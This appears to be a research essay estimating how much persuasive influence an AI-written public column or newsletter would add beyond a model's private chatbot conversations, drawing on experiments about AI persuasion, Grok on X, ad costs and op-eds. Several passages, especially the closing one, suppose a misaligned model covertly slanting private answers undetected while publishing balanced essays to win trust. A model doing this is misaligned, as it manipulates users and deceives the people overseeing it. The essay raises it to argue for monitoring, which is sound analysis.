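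Some of the reduction in both studies may reflect what people were willing to report. Someone who has just read that an AI may manipulate them might not want to admit that it changed their mind. Warnings also don't always work. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand told believers in conspiracy theories that a chatbot would try to change their minds, it persuaded them about as well as before. Orchinik and Rand suggest that factual beliefs may respond differently from political attitudes. The content of the warnings may matter too. Orchinik and Rand's warnings said that the AI might be one-sided, which gives people a more specific reason for doubt than saying that it will try to persuade them.

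Readers of an opinion column already expect an argument, so they would learn less from a notice about intent than participants in these experiments did. The notice would be more useful on a newsletter of reflections, whose readers may not expect persuasion. A general warning can also cover aims that the publisher doesn't know about and so can't disclose, which matters if the model might be misaligned. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that such disclosures may lose their effect as people get used to them, which is a particular concern for a notice that appears every week.

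### Arguing back

Being openly an AI could make an author more persuasive. In Tomaino's experiments, people who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and were easier to persuade. They used words such as "but" and "however" less often, and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino's explanation is that when people argue, they come up with reasons for what they already think, which strengthens their original opinion. People also enjoy changing another person's mind, but they don't expect that satisfaction from arguing with an AI.

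Two further tests support this account. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers gave participants a reason to argue, whether by telling them that the AI could be persuaded or by asking them to try to persuade their partner.

The advantage disappeared when participants received a one-way message, so it is unlikely to carry over to a column or newsletter. Readers can still object in their heads, but this result suggests that they do so about as much with a human author as with an AI. The result also agrees with the small difference that Gallegos and colleagues found between AI and human labels. It is less clear whether the advantage would carry over to a social media account that answers its followers. Followers could argue with it, but they might also argue for the benefit of onlookers, who can change their minds even if the AI can't.

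Even in private conversation, other researchers have not consistently found an advantage for AI. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues had a model argue against conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs held by 955 people. The model was about equally persuasive whether the researchers described it as an AI tool or as a human expert.

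*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite of what Tomaino found. Participants who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 discussed it with a chatbot. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points if they knew they were talking with an AI, and by about 13 if they thought they were talking with a human, such as a journalist (a difference of 5.9 points, interval 2.6 to 9.2). Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral, but there was no clear difference in how much they argued back.

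Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. If suspicious people are also harder to persuade, excluding them made the human label look more effective. The excluded participants had similar initial beliefs to the others, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The topics may explain some of the disagreement. Tomaino's example is whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Little is at stake in that choice, and the main obstacle to persuasion may be the urge to argue. In a health crisis, people may care more about whether they can trust the source. Over many experiments, the differences seem to balance out. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants, in which AI and human communicators did not differ in their effect on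 attitudes. Being an AI should therefore neither greatly help nor greatly hurt a columnist's ability to persuade, at least when the columnist relies on evidence.

### Grok's replies on X

In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the audience. Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, speaks in public without a guaranteed one. Since March 2025, users of the social media platform X have been able to request a public reply from Grok by tagging it in a post. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) counted more than 7.1 million posts tagging Grok in the last week of August 2025. Grok answered about 62% of the requests over the three months they studied.

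Few people see a typical AI reply. Mei and colleagues examined English-language replies from August to November 2025 and found that half had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 requests from spring 2025, in all languages. The median reply was displayed 44 times and received no likes, reposts or replies. The posts that people asked about averaged about 1.2 million views, although a few very popular posts must account for much of that average. An AI that replies under a popular post evidently does not get that post's audience, because about 80% of the requests were themselves replies, deep enough in a discussion that most readers never reached them.

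A few of Grok's replies do much better. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million posts from discussions involving Grok. Grok's replies averaged 39 likes, and human replies averaged 55. Grok's average is far above the median of zero, which suggests that a small share of its replies received most of the likes, although this sample may also contain more popular discussions. Within the same discussion, Grok's replies received about 8% fewer likes and 38% fewer replies than human ones.

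Migliarini and colleagues suspect that Grok gets few replies because it lacks the emotion and shared identity that make people respond to each other online. Alternatively, people may see no point in arguing with an AI, as Tomaino found, or a factual answer may settle the question. If so, a reply from Grok that nobody responds to could still have changed someone's mind.

Grok's exchanges often involve disputed subjects. Bobek and colleagues classified 38% of them as political, about ten times the share that Zu found in mostly private chatbot conversations, though the two studies define politics differently. Users also asked Grok to settle arguments. In Mei and colleagues' sample, 21.7% of exchanges involved fact-checking and 12.8% involved requests for opinions or advice.

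Some evidence suggests that these answers affect beliefs. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) analyzed 1.67 million requests for fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity, another AI assistant on X. They also found that reading the assistants' fact-checks changed how accurate people thought a claim was, about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When people knew which assistant had written a fact-check, Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's. A specific name can therefore matter even though the general label "AI" hardly does, so a well-known model's reputation would affect how people respond to its column.

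Grok's small audience is weak evidence about how many readers an AI columnist would have. Grok speaks only when someone calls on it, about a subject that person chooses, while a columnist chooses the subject and appears where readers are already looking. But Grok's record shows that an AI's fame is not enough to make people read what it writes.

### Curiosity and influence

An AI can also attract an audience because it is new. Bobek and colleagues describe Grok's use as widespread but shallow, since 76.8% of the users in their data called on it only once. They suggest that some of these users were just trying it out. The true share of one-time users is probably lower, because the data are a sample of Grok's replies. If the sample included one reply in ten, someone who called on Grok ten times would be more likely to appear in it once than several times.

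The newsletter Anthropic set up for Claude Opus 3 is the closest real example of a public channel for an AI. Curiosity is an obvious reason to subscribe, since few people have read essays that a retired model wrote on subjects it chose. Some subscribers may miss using the model, while others may study AI or want to see whether the essays are any good. A subscriber count would include all of them but would not show how many read past the first few essays or came to agree with any. Someone who reads an essay as a sample of AI writing may pay close attention to it without considering whether its argument is right.

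Covert accounts, by contrast, pose as people, so they can't attract readers who are curious about AI, and they have to compete with everyone else who posts. The operations in OpenAI's first threat report, which Tadepalli cites as a sign that AI persuasion achieves little outside experiments, drew very little attention. Because they had so few readers to persuade, they are better evidence about attracting readers than about persuasion.

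Views, likes and subscriptions don't show whether an AI has influenced people or only made them curious. A researcher could measure influence by randomly assigning some people to receive an AI's newsletter for several months, as Kalla did with chatbots, and comparing their opinions with those of people who did not receive it. Recording which issues of the newsletter people opened would also show whether they kept reading after the novelty wore off.

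## What a public channel would add to existing conversations

Without such an experiment, the best available way to estimate an AI newsletter's influence is to multiply the number of people it reaches by its average effect per person. The same calculation works for a model's private conversations, so the two can be compared.

### Reach multiplied by effect

Ben Tappin, who led the Levers study with Hackenburg, uses this calculation in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* to argue that a message's reach matters more in practice than its persuasiveness, which is what most studies measure, because reach varies far more. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but highly persuasive messages are rarely that many times as persuasive as average ones. An ordinary message with a huge audience therefore usually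 changes more minds than a highly persuasive message with a typical audience.

Suppose a post reaches 1,000 people and changes the minds of 1% of them, or 10 people. A post three times as persuasive would change 30 minds, while an equally persuasive post with a hundred times the audience would change 1,000. In the contest with experts, the largest gap between the AI and any group of people was about threefold. Reach varies far more than that. On X, the posts people asked Grok about averaged tens of thousands of times as many views as a typical Grok reply.

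The argument works best for texts that people encounter in the same way. The setting can change an effect much more than the wording does. In Kalla's experiment, one overt conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion. Reach is also easy to overstate, because a view counts the same whether someone reads to the end or scrolls past, and the extra readers a popular text attracts may care less about its subject than the first ones did. Comparing a column with private conversations therefore requires estimates of both reach and effect.

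### The price of attention

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of reaching people as well as persuading them. It uses the political scientist John Zaller's two-step account of persuasion, in which a person must receive a message before they can accept it.

In the first experiment, a chatbot running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for in-state tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained after five weeks, and the cost estimates are based on that remaining effect.

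Chen and colleagues assumed that a YouTube ad moves a viewer only 1% as much as it moves a study participant told to watch carefully. That reduces the effect from 5 points to 0.05, so persuading one voter takes 2,000 views, which cost $100 at 5 cents each.

For the chatbot, they tried three ways of finding people to talk with it, two of them through ads on Meta's social networks. They assumed that these people would move as much as the participants in the experiment, so that 20 conversations persuade one voter:

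| How people came to the chatbot | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Ads on Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| Ads on Meta offering $1 for a conversation | $2.64 | $53 |
| Payment through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The chatbot's replies cost about 5 cents per conversation on Meta. Nearly all the remaining cost is spent on getting people's attention, which supports the view that attention is the scarce resource.

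The estimate is much weaker evidence that chatbots are cheaper than ads, because Chen and colleagues discounted the ad's effect by 99% and did not discount the chatbot's. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the ad's effect would survive outside an experiment, and used the lowest answer, 1%. The highest answer was 60% and the median was 14%. Using the median, persuading a voter through advertising costs about $7. Ads become cheaper than even the Prolific chatbot once they keep slightly more than 2% of their effect.

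The estimate of the chatbot's cost is probably too low as well, because the people who came through Meta engaged less than the participants on Prolific. Newer chatbots are more persuasive, but an effect one and a half times as large would cut the cost by only a third.

Finding enough people is also difficult. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to produce 5,500 persuaded voters.

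At the prices in the table, buying people's attention for 100,000 conversations would cost roughly $240,000 to $370,000. An established newspaper would give a model that kind of attention for free.

Making content easier to produce does little to relieve this shortage of attention. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues, in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), expect AI to reinforce people's existing habits more than it changes them. They also expect that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* gives as a reason that every new message competes with all the others, and with entertainment, for a fixed amount of attention. It acknowledges that AI content could matter more on subjects where little else is available.

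These are forecasts, but they are consistent with the five-cent replies, which nobody reads unless someone pays for an audience. They also suggest that writing quickly would help a model little as a columnist, because a newspaper has room for only a few columns and the advantage comes from getting one of them.

Nyhan and colleagues see more danger in governments that control the development of AI, because they could build their preferred account of events into the models. This influence would work through private conversations and would not need a public channel.

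### A written message compared with a dialogue

A reader of a column gets one text and no replies. The Levers study measured what this costs in persuasion. Some participants read a 200-word message by a model instead of talking with it, and Hackenburg and colleagues compared the effects:

| Model | Written message (scale points) | Additional effect of a dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 | +2.9 |
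| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | +3.6 |

The written message had about two-thirds of the dialogue's effect with both models. (The paper reports GPT-4o's gain as 41%, but 2.9 is about 48% of 6.1.) A column would therefore need about 1.5 readers for every chatbot conversation to have the same total effect. This disadvantage is small compared with the differences in reach that Tappin describes. It may not apply to every subject, since Argyle and colleagues found no clear difference between messages and conversations.

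The message also took much less time to read than a dialogue took to complete. Most adults read 200 words in about a minute, while the dialogues in the Levers study averaged nine minutes. The message was several times as persuasive per minute. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people outside an experiment would keep up a long, demanding political discussion with an AI. More people might read a short article, so a written format could partly make up for persuading each person less by reaching more people. A full-length column has room for more evidence than a 200-word message, but readers may not finish it.

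### What newspaper columns do to their readers

Research on human writers gives a better idea of how persuasive a full column can be. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned members of the public to read nothing or one of five published op-eds (newspaper opinion articles), on subjects such as a flat tax and funding for the Amtrak railway. They ran a similar experiment, using four of the op-eds, on what they call elites, including journalists, congressional staff, lawyers and policy professionals.

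Reading an op-ed had an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations among 3,571 members of the public and 0.28 among 2,181 elites, according to corrected figures in *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*. NZ Herald reports that 50% of the control group agreed with a given op-ed's position, compared with 65% to 70% of those who had just read it. About half of the difference disappeared within ten days, but the rest remained after a month.

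These effects are large. The effect on the public was larger than the 0.36 SD that one overt conversation with a chatbot produced in Kalla's experiment, although the comparison is loose because the subjects and questions differed. The control group read nothing, so politeness may have inflated the first ratings, though probably not those a month later. The op-eds hardly changed opinions on subjects they did not discuss, which suggests that readers responded to the arguments.

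Democrats, Republicans and independents moved in the op-eds' direction by similar amounts, so the effect was not limited to readers who already agreed. An AI could probably persuade people about as well with the same text, because later research found that AI labels made little difference to how persuasive written messages were.

But the participants were paid to read. Coppock and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers randomly sent people in Virginia the Washington Post, the Washington Times or neither. The newspapers had little effect on what people knew about politics or thought about events, although receiving either one increased support for the Democratic candidate for governor. Many recipients may hardly have read the paper, and people who are sent a column may not finish it either.

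This difference also affects what op-eds seem to cost. The researchers estimated 50 cents to $3 per mind changed, according to a World Economic Forum article (2018), far below the prices for ads and chatbots. But Chen and colleagues assumed that ads lose 99% of their effect outside an experiment. Under the same assumption, op-eds would cost $50 to $300 per mind changed. Most of op-eds' apparent advantage could therefore come from a more generous assumption about readers.

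An outlet can influence what people discuss without persuading them. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), King, Schneer and White recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets. Small groups of these outlets agreed to publish articles on a chosen subject, such as immigration or jobs, in a week the researchers picked at random. The articles increased discussion of the subject on Twitter across the country. Over the week, the additional posts on the subject equaled about 63% of a normal day's total, or roughly a tenth of what people would otherwise have posted about it that week.

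A small publication can therefore influence what people talk about, which is easier than influencing what they conclude. The outlets were established and published together, so one newsletter by an AI would probably have a smaller effect. It might still attract more attention than other newsletters of its size if journalists found an AI's opinions newsworthy.

### Whether repeated exposure adds up

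A columnist writes every week, so a single article may not show how much influence a column has. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the effects of partisan news last and whether they accumulate. In the first of three experiments, 7,393 Americans took surveys a week apart. Some read a Fox News article against legalizing marijuana, an MSNBC article in favor of it, or an article about grocery shopping.

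The Fox article still had a detectable effect two weeks later, while the MSNBC article had no clear effect at any point. In another experiment, people who watched an MSNBC clip about breaking up large technology companies wanted the government to break up, on average, 0.49 more companies from a list of nine than people who watched a cooking video. A week later the difference was 0.23. The results varied across outlets and questions, but brief exposure to a news item can evidently affect opinions for at least a week.

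To test whether the effects add up, the researchers compared people who received the same outlet's article twice, a week apart, with people who received it only the second time. They found no reliable sign that two articles had a larger effect than one. However, no combination of articles had more than 148 readers, and the estimates were extremely uncertain. For Fox, the effect of two articles could have been anywhere from nearly six times the effect of one to almost five times that effect in the opposite direction. Baum and colleagues calculate that a conclusive experiment would need an unrealistic number of participants.

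The uncertainty matters a good deal for a newsletter. Suppose each weekly essay on the same policy changes the minds of 5% of readers, and half of this effect fades before the next essay and half lasts. If every essay adds its full effect, about a third of readers will have changed their minds just after the twelfth (5% + 11 × 2.5% = 32.5%). If later essays only restore what has faded, the figure will still be 5%. The second seems closer to the truth, because readers will have heard the best arguments by the second or third essay. Earlier experiments that Baum and colleagues cite found that repetition adds less than the first exposure, or nothing.

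A columnist could avoid repetition by writing about a different subject each week, but op-eds mostly change opinions on the subject they discuss. A columnist who covers twelve policies might shift opinion slightly on each rather than greatly on one.

### A column compared with stealth persuasion

These results make it possible to compare a column with a model's private conversations in terms of people who change sides. Consider a model with 500 million users, fewer than half as many as ChatGPT has in a week. If stealth persuasion changes the minds of 1% of them, it moves 5 million people. A column that changes the minds of 5% of its 100,000 readers moves 5,000. To match the private conversations, the column would need

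(500 million × 1%) ÷ 5% = 100 million readers.

The calculation depends on several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful:

- **The model pushes one view everywhere.** It argues for the same side of the same policy whenever the subject comes up, with every user. The policy also has to matter to users in every country, or the relevant audience is much smaller.
- **Nobody notices or stops it.** Users, journalists, researchers and the developer all miss the slant for about eight weeks.
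- **Stealth persuasion moves 1% of users.** This is Kalla's estimate, which may be due to chance.
- **The column moves 5% of its readers.** Op-eds raised agreement by 15 to 20 percentage points at first and by about half as much after a month. The lower figure allows for less attentive readers, but it is a guess.
- **All 100,000 people read the column.** Subscribers who leave it unopened don't count.
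- **Every person who changes sides counts equally.** A senator counts the same as someone who never votes.

The 1% should be applied only to users who disagree with the view a model pushes, because everyone in Kalla's experiment talked to a chatbot that argued against their own view. If users are evenly divided, 1% of those who disagree is 0.5% of all users, or 2.5 million people, and the column would need 50 million readers.

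Other assumptions change the result more:

| Case | Users | Share moved in private | People moved in private | Readers the column needs to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 500 million | 1% | 5 million | 100 million |
| A tenth of the stealth effect | 500 million | 0.1% | 500,000 | 10 million |
| A model with few users | 50,000 | 1% | 500 | 10,000 |
| A model that pushes no view in private | 500 million | 0% | 0 | Any number |

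The column adds little to the influence of a very popular model that can persuade people secretly. Under the starting assumptions, it raises the total number of people persuaded by 0.1%. The column would persuade more people than secret persuasion only if secret persuasion worked on fewer than one user in 100,000. Even if repetition raised the share of readers the column persuades from 5% to a third, it would persuade only about 33,000 people.

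The column moves more people than private conversations do when the model has few users. A model with 50,000 users moves 500 of them in private, while its column moves 5,000 readers. The two totals are equal at 500,000 users. A retired model might have few users, as might a small company's model that more people are curious about than use. A column in an established newspaper would greatly increase such a model's influence, but one in a newsletter with a few thousand readers would move only a few hundred people.

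The last row of the table covers a model that doesn't try to shift its users' opinions, or that would be caught if it did. Its private conversations may still influence people, but they don't move opinion towards a position the model has chosen. Only its column would do that, however many users it had. Private conversations therefore make a column unimportant only if the model is able and willing to use them to persuade. A column gives an honest model influence it did not have before, although 5,000 converts is a modest number and everyone can see how the model won them.

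Overlap between the two audiences makes little difference. Even if every reader of the column also used the model, private conversations would have persuaded only 1% of them, and the column could still persuade most of the others. The column adds little either way, because it has far fewer readers than the model has users.

### What the calculation leaves out

A columnist chooses the subject, whereas in a chatbot conversation the user usually does. This matters most for policies that users rarely mention, such as the rules for AI companies. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, one in 1,000 raises such a policy over eight weeks, and the conversation changes the minds of 5% of those who do. That is 25,000 people, compared with 5,000 for the column. If only one user in 10,000 raises it, the conversations change the minds of 2,500 people, half as many as the column. A columnist can also choose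 when to raise the policy, such as in the week before a vote.

The calculation also treats all readers alike, but a column's readers may be unusually influential. Coppock and colleagues cite research finding that lawmakers share op-eds during debates to persuade their colleagues. The op-eds in their experiment had about half as large an effect on elites as on the public, but persuading one legislator might matter more than persuading thousands of voters. Journalists who don't use the model might also report on the column and spread its argument to people who hadn't read it, or they might report only that an AI had written something odd.

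A regular column could build a following. Readers who come to like an author may consider later arguments more patiently, but this is a guess, since the research on repeated exposure tested news items from large outlets over a week or two. Some followers might also choose to discuss the column's subject with the model in private. In Kalla's experiment, one overt conversation changed the answers of about one person in five. If a tenth of 100,000 readers had such a conversation and it was as effective, about 2,000 people would be moved in addition to the column's 5,000. Few people accepted an invitation to chat on Meta, so the actual number could be much lower.

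Readers of a column also know that others have read it, and that those others know this too. Private conversations lack this common knowledge, which is particularly useful for actions that make sense only when others join in, such as a boycott or a protest. Someone who already agrees with a boycott may do nothing until they know that thousands of others have read the same appeal. Counting the people who change sides misses this effect, because some of the people who act agreed all along.

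The same openness makes a column easier to resist. Critics can check its facts, point out what it leaves out and publish a reply that many of the same readers will see. A misleading answer in a private chat usually has one reader, who may not know enough to object. The model could also tell different users contradictory things, which it could not do in a column without someone noticing. When researchers corrected a model's false claims about conspiracy theories, belief fell below where it had started, so a misleading column might lose more support than it gained among readers who saw a rebuttal, though not all of them would.

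A columnist also cannot answer each reader's objection. A reader who doubts the cost and stops at the second paragraph will not reach the answer in the ninth, whereas a chatbot could respond at once. The column's disadvantage is probably greatest with readers who have unusual objections, because an author writing for everyone has little reason to address them.

An editor can refuse a column, and a developer can review every essay before publication, as Anthropic's staff do for Claude Opus 3. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of private conversations this way. A column is therefore a relatively safe place for a model to argue for something, but a harmless column is weak evidence about what the model does elsewhere. A misaligned model could publish balanced essays to earn people's trust while slanting its private answers, so reviewing the essays can't replace monitoring the conversations.
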